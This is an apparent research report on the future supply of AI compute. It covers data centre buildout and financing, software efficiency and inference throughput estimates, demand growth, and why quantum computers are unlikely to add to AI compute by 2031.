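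Experts in one survey gave a more moderate forecast, with a median of 7.4% of American electricity going to AI in 2030. The United States used about 4,200 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that consumption will rise by close to 2% a year through 2030. The 7.4% share would then be about 340 TWh, or 52 GW of capacity at 75% use. That is roughly three quarters of the electricity that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use worldwide, so the two forecasts are close if most AI data centres remain in the United States.

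### How much will companies build in 2027?

The sharpest disagreement is about how much data centre capacity will be added in 2027. In October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world would add over 50 GW that year, about as much as had been built in total up to 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had looked at an earlier version of the forecast, which he quoted as 43 GW, and had a "hunch" that only about 25 GW would be finished.

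SemiAnalysis follows the construction of individual buildings. It counts more than 24 GW at 40 campuses that are in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Most are over half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. It also finds that American hyperscalers are starting more construction than ever, and that customers had signed just under $1 trillion of data-centre leases in 2026 that they cannot cancel. (The subtitle of the same analysis gives $1.3 trillion.)

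If the 40 campuses open on time in 2027, they will almost reach Gerstner's figure by themselves, and his forecast would be right only if almost no other site in the world opened that year. It could also be right if many of the 40 are late, since a site delayed from November to February counts towards 2028. Sites delayed from 2026 into 2027 would offset part of that loss.

The evidence for the second half of the 50 GW is weaker. SemiAnalysis describes the 40 campuses as a tiny share of the sites in advanced construction, but they account for about 40% of the 60 GW it estimates is under construction. To exceed 50 GW, developers would have to finish more than 26 of the other 36 GW by the end of 2027, or complete some projects not started by October. SemiAnalysis says its model already allows for delays, but a signed lease does not guarantee delivery of a transformer, and the company sells the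 data on which the forecast rests.

The supply of AI compute depends as much on chips as on data centres. The IEA cites analysts who think the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production to about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and other overheads, each year's servers would need 30 to 35 GW of facility power. That is close to the 33 GW in AI 2027's forecast and not far above the 28 GW that late-2025 wafer output could support. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors may replace data centres as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

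So 50 GW of new data centres would provide less than 50 GW of new AI compute. Some of the space would go to ordinary servers, some would take chips that had been waiting for power, and the rest might stand partly empty until more chips arrived. Even if SemiAnalysis is right about the buildings, the construction and chip evidence together suggests 30 to 35 GW of new AI capacity in 2027, including cooling.

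### Who pays for it?

An advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its computing equipment, according to the IEA. That is five to ten times the cost per gigawatt of a nuclear power station. In the agency's central case, data centres require $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. Building and equipping 50 GW of AI data centres in a single year would cost $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion, more than half of that five-year total.

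Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for new data centres out of the cash their businesses generate. The largest hyperscalers and specialised AI cloud companies have announced capital spending of $715 billion for 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The IEA expects this spending to absorb almost all the cash from the hyperscalers' operations. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

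After that point, growth depends on outside money. Suppose spending and operating cash flow are both $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that spending has been growing 70% a year. If that continues and cash flow grows 20% a year, the companies will be short by $350 billion in 2027 and about $1 trillion in 2028. AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect interest rates to rise as data centres compete with other borrowers for capital.

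Lenders will want to see revenue. A gigawatt that costs $45 billion might include $36 billion of equipment that lasts five years, or $7.2 billion a year. Electricity adds less than $0.5 billion a year if it costs $70 per megawatt-hour. The site therefore has to earn about $7.7 billion a year before it pays for staff, interest or profit, and 50 GW of such sites would need about $385 billion. Developers accept expensive on-site generation because doubling the price of electricity adds about 6% to these costs, while a year's delay leaves equipment worth billions of dollars idle.

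The IEA noted in April that the main AI model developers had reported a fivefold increase in revenue over the previous year. Investors have been less confident. The market value of the hyperscalers rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025 and then stagnated until at least February 2026, while the specialised AI cloud companies lost almost all their gains.

The IEA appears more concerned about this risk than Epoch AI. The IEA thinks the pace of construction will depend on market sentiment, because companies can no longer fund it alone. Epoch AI studied how Anthropic pays for its compute and concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Both can be right, because a loss of confidence would mostly reduce what opens in 2028 and later. Signed leases and orders already cover much of the construction for 2027.

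### Local opposition

Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres being built in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Residents object to their environmental effects and to the possibility of higher electricity bills.

The effect on bills depends on the local grid. Where power stations have spare capacity, a large new customer can lower everyone's prices by sharing the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, the utility has to build more plants, and households may pay for ones that serve a data centre or that stand idle because the data centre was never built. Regulators or utilities in 24 states have approved or proposed rules to prevent this. Some require data centres to pay for a minimum amount of power for up to 20 years, whether they use it or not.

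In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the IEA. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, those projects would total 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if their reported values exclude chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that local moratoriums matter less than people think, and a developer who loses one site can often move to another. But moving takes time, and the new site may have a longer wait for power. Further delays followed the midterm elections of November 2026, and forecasters cut their spending estimates that same month. Opposition is more likely to affect supply after 2027, because most of the sites due next year already have their permits and much of their equipment.

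### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid grid queues and local opposition by putting AI chips in space, where solar panels can have almost constant sunlight. So far they have flown only small machines. A Chinese group launched twelve computing satellites in May 2025, and that November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, which it used to run and train small language models. Google researchers estimated in 2025 that powering chips could cost about as much in orbit as on the ground if launch prices fell to around $200 per kilogram, perhaps in the mid-2030s. Critics point out that a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it. A panel at 50°C radiates about 1.1 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a gigawatt would need some 900,000 square metres of radiators, even before allowing for the heat they absorb from the Sun and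 the Earth. Technicians also cannot easily replace a failed chip. The economic objection is stronger, because electricity is only about 6% of the yearly cost in the example above, so free sunlight would save little compared with the price of the chips. Orbit would be worth the expense mainly if developers could not get power on Earth at a reasonable price, and it is unlikely to add noticeably to AI compute supply by 2031.

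## How much do software efficiency gains add?

Installed chips can do more useful work each year as the software on them improves. Better training methods reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Better model designs reduce the computing needed for each token served to users. Better low-level code keeps each chip busier. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) gives an example of better low-level code. The company's optimisation system, Maxwell, tuned the software that serves a DeepSeek model on Nvidia's B200 chips. The tuned software reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, on the same hardware.

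### Effective compute and double counting

The software gain in effective compute is a ratio of operation counts:

effective compute = physical compute × (operations needed with the base year's methods ÷ operations needed with today's methods)

A developer with twice as many chips that needs a third as many operations to reach the same result has six times the effective compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made early use of this measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* to show the growth of computing budgets and the progress of methods in a single chart.

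Multiplying growth rates for software and physical compute works only if they measure separate things, and falling prices often reflect gains in both. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13x a year. Multiplying that by 2.5x growth in physical compute gives about 32x, but this counts better chips twice. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which leaves 13 ÷ 1.3 = 10x for everything else, including cuts in profit margins. Shorter number formats are also counted twice when they are included in both chip speed and software gains.

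Gains in training and serving can overlap too. If a developer gets the same ability from a smaller model, both training and running it take fewer operations. Each hour of a chip's time goes to one job or the other, so a threefold gain in both makes the stock of chips three times as productive, not nine times.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges other weaknesses in the measure. Some calculations have to happen in sequence, so more chips cannot speed them up. Software improvements may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities much faster than they make new ones possible.

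### Less compute to train a model

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.83x a year. Its total gain of 22,000x averages only 2.5x a year over the full eleven years.

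Models also grew much larger over this period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of ten, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). That paper's own reconstruction, based on experiments, gives 3,360x. A later estimate by Ho and colleagues, cited by Genewein and colleagues, is much higher, at about 6x a year for modern models.

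| Estimate | Method | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Operations needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier | 2012–2019 | 44x | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Comparison of hundreds of language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000x | 2.5x–2.8x |
| The same with Whitfill's correction | Allows for growing budgets | 2012–2023 | about 2,200x | 2.0x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 3,360x | 2.1x |
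| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on many benchmarks | Recent models | – | about 6x |

Over five years, software efficiency gains of 2x a year multiply effective compute by 32, while gains of 6x a year multiply it by about 7,800. The two illustrative growth paths for physical capacity differ by only a factor of two in 2031, so a forecast of effective compute depends far more on the rate of software gains than on the number of chips.

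The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, score much better on benchmarks. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to such models was equivalent to a 10x increase in training compute. But these models produce many more tokens per answer, so they shift some of the compute from training to inference.

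### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gains came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the Transformer's, gives a predicted gain of 21.7x over the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. A model with all the improvements gained only 7.9x.

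They then trained both designs at different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at an easy target and 29x at a harder one that took more compute. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

352 (early Transformer instead of LSTM) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The unrounded product is the 3,360x in the table. The 352x and 3.7x factors both grow with the training budget, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the same years of progress give a gain of about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years.

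The long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million weights to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, makes a small error in either slope large. However, changing the difference between the slopes by 25% still left most of the gain dependent on scale. The experiments did not test improvements in training data, which could explain some of the remaining 6.5x gap to the 2024 estimate. They also cover nothing after 2023.

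If most gains appear only in very large models, software progress will slow when training compute grows more slowly. When training compute grows at its historical rate of about 4.1x a year, a series of modern Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. If training compute only doubled each year, the same relationship would give an efficiency gain of about 27% a year. Effective compute would then grow 2.5x a year instead of 6.7x, so a shortage of chips or power would slow its growth more than forecasts of physical compute suggest.

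The 63% also depends on the baseline. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series has a constant 2x advantage, so its measured progress is zero. A high historical rate therefore does not guarantee any improvement on today's models, and improving on them may require a new design. Smaller developers would gain less from each advance and might not recognise a good one, because its benefit looks modest in a small experiment.

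Falling prices are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Roodman and Bye found that less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. Small, cheap models have clearly improved a lot, perhaps partly because developers train them on the output of larger ones. If so, gains that first need a huge training run reach small models later.

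### What one rack can serve

Inference is easier to model than training because its limits are physical. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell racks could produce. It assumes every rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token. The main case assumes an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

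The 72 chips in a GB200 rack can together do 720 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. Arithmetic and data movement can happen at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time for a stage = the longer of (time for arithmetic, time to move data)

The rack first reads the prompt. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight, so 8,000 tokens take 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which the rack does in 0.7 milliseconds (ms). Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, brings the total to about 1 ms per user. The rack also loads the model's 500 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.9 ms. It does this only once for everyone in the group, so with hundreds of users, arithmetic is the limit.

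To write the answer, the rack reloads the weights for every token, which takes 868 ms for a thousand tokens no matter how many users share the rack. Reading the stored context of each conversation adds about 0.5 ms per user. The arithmetic also takes about 0.5 ms per user, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

Providers raise output by batching, which serves many users each time the rack loads the weights. They also overlap reading and writing. While the rack writes responses for one group of users, its idle arithmetic units read the next group's prompts. For a group of 869 users, the two stages take about 2.2 seconds one after the other and 1.3 seconds when they overlap. The table applies Epoch AI's formula with both techniques and does not subtract real-world losses.

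| Users served at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Above about 870 users, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding more users to the group only makes everyone wait longer. With a smaller group, a provider can offer faster answers at a higher cost per token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off in more detail, including delays and limited bandwidth between chips.

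The third technique is drafting, or speculative decoding. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each correct guess saves one loading of the large model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing for a group of a given size, but raises total output by only 1.6x to 2x because it doesn't speed up the reading stage. Drafting stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

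Epoch AI compared its model with 111 published test runs and found that it overestimated output by a factor of about five on average, though the error was smaller for the fastest runs. The model fit the runs best with racks reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, and with an extra delay of 5 ms per token. These corrections cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

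The percentages also suggest how much output better code could add. Perfect use would multiply output by about 1.5 where arithmetic is the limit (1 ÷ 0.65) and by about 3.3 where memory is (1 ÷ 0.30). A threefold improvement like doubleAI's is near the top of that range, so providers can't expect to repeat it every year.

### From one rack to the world

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks by the end of 2025, so together they could produce:

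400,000 × 27,000 = 10.8 billion tokens per second

Another 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 bring the total to about 20 billion, assuming 8,000-token prompts. Coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, send much longer prompts. The last column below multiplies output by the number of prompt tokens per answer token.

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Answer tokens per second | Prompt tokens per second |
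|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the shortest prompts to the longest. A factor of 16 arises because the racks process 16 times as much input for every answer. The remaining factor of 2.5 arises because attention arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, and because each user's stored context takes longer to load for every new token.

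The bottom figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent usually resends most of the same context at each step, and a provider that has saved the processed version can reuse it. Saving it takes a lot of memory, though. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the chips' HBM, so providers have to move stored context to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and retrieve it efficiently.

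The range is best read as the capacity of one set of machines for one mid-sized model. It is too low as a world total because Blackwell racks made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute at the time. Two other factors work in the opposite direction. Developers use many of those racks for training, and Epoch AI guesses that leading models such as GPT-5.5 are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6.

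### How fast is inference capacity growing?

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the number of tokens that the world's chips could serve with a model of fixed size to grow 3.4x a year, the same rate it gave for computing power. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1x a year.

Jason Li reports a higher figure in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a newer measurement that Epoch AI published in November. He found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6x while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The 4.6x comes from Epoch AI's inference index, which also counts memory and chip links, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The extra factor of about 1.8 is therefore probably mostly a hardware gain that a count of H100e misses. Multiplying the 4.6x by improvements in memory or rack design would count those improvements twice.

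Software gains in serving are harder to isolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate these gains at about 3x a year for open models. Combined with their estimate of 1.5x for hardware, this would reduce the cost of running a fixed task by 4.5x a year. In one study they cite, prices fell faster, by 5x to 10x a year. Genewein and colleagues attribute the difference to serving optimisations and price competition.

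Roodman and Bye's findings fit this explanation. The price of a given level of performance falls 75x a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7x a year two years later, perhaps because companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The later rate is close to 4.5x, which suggests it is a better guide to how fast the underlying cost falls than the 13x average.

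### Is demand growing faster?

The number of tokens Google processes has grown by around 10x a year, and so has an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. That estimate was about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026, including prompts. If users send eight tokens for every one they receive, the answers amount to less than 0.6 billion tokens per second. The Blackwell racks could easily have served that many if the prompts were short.

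Programmers use far more tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million answer tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million answer tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily each used 1 million to 25 million answer tokens a day, together they would need 0.2 to 4 billion per second.

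The table shows how long capacity would last if demand grew 10x a year and supply 3.4x, starting from Epoch AI's figures.

| Length of prompt | Capacity at the start | Demand starts at 0.2 billion | Demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 10 months | Already short |

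If supply grew 4.6x a year instead, each of these periods would be about 40% longer. Prompt length changes them more, so the date of a shortage depends more on growth in agents' work than on the exact growth rate of supply.

Users of the leading models already noticed a shortage in 2026. Anthropic reduced its quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at quieter times. Epoch AI expects such shortages to raise the price of the largest models and everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly. The largest models can therefore be in short supply while the price of any given level of ability falls.

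### Does efficiency free up chips?

If software lets one chip do the work of three, companies might buy fewer chips. The opposite argument goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that better steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies it to AI, arguing that cheaper models lead customers to spend more in total. The outcome depends on two growth rates:

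change in compute needed = growth in use ÷ growth in efficiency

Efficiency gains free up chips only when use grows more slowly than efficiency. With use growing 10x a year and software efficiency 3x, the compute needed grows 3.3x. This is close to the 3.4x growth in supply that Epoch AI estimated in May, so the figures are consistent with customers using all of the software gain and all of the new chips. The comparison is rough because the usage data count tokens from small and large models equally.

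Rising spending also supports the rebound argument. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reported. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip rental prices also rose in early 2026, but they should have fallen if efficiency gains had left chips idle.

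This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth. Models also became able to do new kinds of work, and companies would probably have wanted more chips for that even if prices had stayed the same. Some of the money also went to training. But the evidence does rule out the simple claim that efficiency has so far reduced the total need for chips.

Whether that continues depends on how much useful work is left for AI to do. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth has to slow soon. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could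 work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. If companies can't find enough valuable tasks for them, further efficiency gains would start to reduce the number of chips companies buy.

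## Could quantum computers add to the supply?

A quantum computer stores information in the states of tiny physical systems, such as single ions or superconducting circuits. For some problems, including code-breaking and the simulation of molecules, it needs far fewer steps than any known method on ordinary chips. AI spends most of its computing time multiplying large matrices. Quantum methods save fewer steps on that task, and each step on a quantum computer is extremely slow, so quantum computers are very unlikely to add noticeably to AI compute supply by 2031.

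### From qubits to logical qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities equal to the squared sizes of the amplitudes, and destroys the superposition. Qubits can also become entangled, so that none of them has a state of its own. Fully describing *n* entangled qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about a trillion for 40 qubits.

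Measuring 40 qubits gives only 40 bits, so they don't do a trillion useful calculations at once. Before the measurement, an algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers add up. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (Buchs, Beck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among *N* unsorted ones in about √*N* steps, while an ordinary search takes about *N*.

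Researchers know how to arrange this cancellation only for certain problems. A quantum computer saves no steps on other problems, so there is no sensible way to express its power as extra FLOP/s. Buchs and colleagues expect quantum machines to work alongside classical computers as accelerators for selected tasks, and some public supercomputing centres already have a quantum computer.

Qubits are also error-prone. On current machines, 0.1% to 1% of basic operations go wrong. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures extra qubits to detect errors without revealing the data, and a program called a decoder works out what to fix.

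For the surface code, the leading scheme for superconducting machines, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, estimate the overhead with this formula:

physical qubits per logical qubit = (4 × log(√10 × *p* ÷ *q*) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ *p*) + 1)²

Here *p* is the error rate of a physical operation and *q* is the target error rate for the logical qubit. For a target of 10⁻¹⁸, each logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical qubits if *p* is 0.1%, and about 900 if *p* is 0.01%. Some newer codes need far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. The company Quantinuum has put eight logical qubits into a block of 30 physical ones (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). However, a block that small can't come close to an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸.

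### The machines of late 2026

Error-corrected computations are still small. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits, using 97 physical qubits. The researchers built the algorithm from fault-tolerant parts, which stop errors from spreading faster than the machine can correct them, but did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

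Quantinuum's Helios machine has also reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, according to *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026). If that is the rate per operation, about 500 operations would still fail in a computation with 100 million.

IBM has published the most detailed plans. In November, IBM (2026) announced a new version of its Nighthawk processor, designed to run 10,000 operations accurately. It has 520 physical qubits, and IBM plans to connect two of these processors in 2027, according to Ramesh (2026), in *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor*. That would bring the total above 1,000 physical qubits about a year earlier than IBM previously planned. IBM's first large fault-tolerant machine, Starling, is due in 2029 and is planned to have about 200 logical qubits (EconoTimes, *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About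 200 Logical Qubits*).

| Company | Plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Two linked Nighthawk chips with over 1,000 physical qubits | 2027 |
| AWS and QuEra | Fault-tolerant quantum computing | By mid-2028 |
| IBM | Starling, with about 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations | 2029 |
| Quantinuum | Apollo, a fault-tolerant machine | – |

*AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the two companies' plan. These are company targets, and outside experts are still testing whether IBM can meet its own. In October, IBM entered the third stage of a programme in which the American defence research agency DARPA examines whether companies can build a fault-tolerant machine (IBM, 2026).

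IBM also says that researchers demonstrated quantum advantage in 2026, meaning a quantum computer did something no classical computer could practically match. On 30 July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a 70-qubit experiment that drew random samples from a complicated distribution in about 15 minutes. The task has no direct use in AI. The method detects errors and discards the affected runs rather than correcting them, although Rojas describes the qubits as error-corrected. A related 70-qubit experiment kept only 0.1% of its runs.

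Other researchers soon computed the exact probabilities of all the samples from the July experiment. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, then reproduced two related experiments on eight Nvidia H200s. For one of them, the IBM and Chicago team had estimated that a classical computer could need up to 10²⁵ seconds. The GPUs took 1,265 seconds and the quantum machine took 1,950. For the other, the GPUs took 864 seconds and the quantum machine took 870, but the GPUs' samples were much closer to the ideal, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908 against 0.349, where 1 is perfect.

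Eight H200s are a tiny fraction of one large AI data centre. Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, wrote that IBM's goal of quantum advantage in 2026 was "generally accepted as met", but these experiments no longer support that claim, though larger ones may. Qiu and colleagues expect their method for the simpler kind of experiment to become impractical on GPU clusters between 80 and 90 qubits.

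### How large must a problem be?

A quantum algorithm that takes fewer steps is faster only if the problem is large enough to make up for the slowness of each step. The size at which the two machines break even is the crossover point. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the slowdown for a given amount of money:

10³ (slower gates) × 10² (error correction) × 10⁸ (less parallel work per dollar) = 10¹³

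They reach the same figure from rental prices. IBM's 27-qubit Falcon processor cost $1.60 per second. A superconducting machine runs about 2 million cycles per second, or 20,000 after error correction slows it by a factor of 100. If it does about ten operations in parallel, a dollar buys roughly 10⁵ logical operations. An H100 costs $2 to $4 an hour and does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸.

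This comparison favors the quantum machine because multiplying two decimal numbers would take many quantum gates. But it may also overstate the machine's cost, because the rental price of a small research machine is a poor guide to what a mass-produced one would cost.

For a search problem, the classical computer needs *N* steps and the quantum computer needs √*N* steps that each cost 10¹³ times as much. They break even when:

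10¹³ × √*N* = *N*, so *N* = 10²⁶

At that size, the quantum computer would need 10¹³ steps, which would take about 16 years at 20,000 steps a second. One possible use in AI is searching for good training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. The largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of had several hundred trials.

Matrix multiplication works the same way. The standard method takes about *n*³ operations for two matrices that are *n* numbers wide, and the quantum method takes about *n*² ÷ *ε*, where *ε* is the allowed error. Ignoring *ε* favours the quantum computer, but the crossover is still at a width of 10¹³. Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights has a width of 16,384. At that width, the quantum method would take 16,384 times fewer steps but cost about 600 million times more. An allowed error of 1% would multiply the quantum method's cost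 by another 100.

The next table repeats the calculation for smaller slowdowns. The last column is for an exponential speedup, which reduces *N* steps to the logarithm of *N*.

| Slowdown | Search: number of items | Matrix multiplication: width | Exponential speedup: number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
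| Size in today's AI | Several hundred trials | About 16,000 | About 10¹³ tokens of training data |

Even a millionfold improvement would leave the crossover for matrix multiplication several hundred times above the width of Llama 3. If the slowdown halved every year, the crossover would take about 29 years to reach that width, and GPUs are improving too. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their growth rates and constants over wide ranges, quantum computers almost never gained an advantage in matrix multiplication before 2050.

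Quantum methods for attention have the same problem. The method that Gundlach and colleagues examine reduces the work for a prompt of *N* tokens from *N*² to about *N*¹·⁵, so at the current slowdown it would save time only for prompts of at least 10²⁶ tokens.

Other kinds of hardware don't clearly help. Trapped-ion gates make fewer errors than superconducting ones, but they are about a thousand times slower and cost about a thousand times more. Neutral-atom machines rent for about a tenth of the price per second, but their gates are about ten times slower. Photonic machines, which use light, could be faster, but there is too little data to tell.

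### Loading the data and reading the answer

The exponential column of the table looks much more promising, with a crossover at just about 50 times the size of today's training datasets, but only if the data are already inside the quantum computer. Loading a trillion numbers one by one takes about a trillion steps, which cancels the speedup.

The proposed solution is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which a quantum computer could query at many addresses in superposition. In the leading design, the bucket brigade, the number of gates each query activates grows only with the logarithm of the memory's size. But the memory needs about as many gates as it has items, and correcting errors in all of them would take work proportional to its size, which would cancel the advantage.

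QRAM without error correction could suit algorithms that query it only a few times. Grover's algorithm makes √*N* queries to search *N* items, so searching 10²⁶ items would need error rates below about 10⁻¹³ per gate, at least ten billion times lower than today's. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that errors and hardware constraints might limit some uses of QRAM to around 2⁴⁰ items, or about a trillion. That is several hundred times below the exponential crossover at the current slowdown.

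Reading the answer is just as hard. A 40-qubit state could hold a trillion trained weights in its amplitudes, but each measurement gives at most 40 bits and destroys the state. Recovering all the weights with an error of 1% would take at least about 10¹⁶ runs of the whole computation.

Most proposals for exponential speedups in machine learning rely on the HHL algorithm, which Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009. It solves a system of linear equations, *Ax = b*, in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. The speedup holds only if the machine can load *b* quickly, each row of the matrix *A* contains very few nonzero numbers, and small changes in *b* do not cause large changes in *x*. The user must also need only a summary of *x*, such as an average, and not the full list.

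Neural networks usually violate at least two of these conditions. In a dense network as wide as Llama 3, each artificial neuron has about 16,000 connections, and a developer needs all the trained weights to run the model on ordinary chips. Simplifying the matrix can remove the quantum advantage, because if it has enough repeated structure, a classical algorithm can also solve the system in a time that grows with a power of the logarithm of its size. Researchers have found several such algorithms since Ewin Tang published one for recommendation systems, and each removed a supposed exponential advantage.

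### Can HHL train a neural network?

In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed an algorithm to meet the conditions. Its training time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the network's size. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, calculated when it would be faster than ordinary training.

Training normally repeats one update thousands of times:

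new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient shows how the model's error changes with each weight. It is not a linear function of the weights, so HHL can't handle it directly. The method first approximates the update with a polynomial, which for a single weight *u* might contain *u*, *u*² and *u*³. Carleman linearisation then treats *u*² and *u*³ as separate unknowns with their own update rules, so that every rule becomes a weighted sum. The rule for *u*³ also involves higher powers, which Wolf and colleagues drop.

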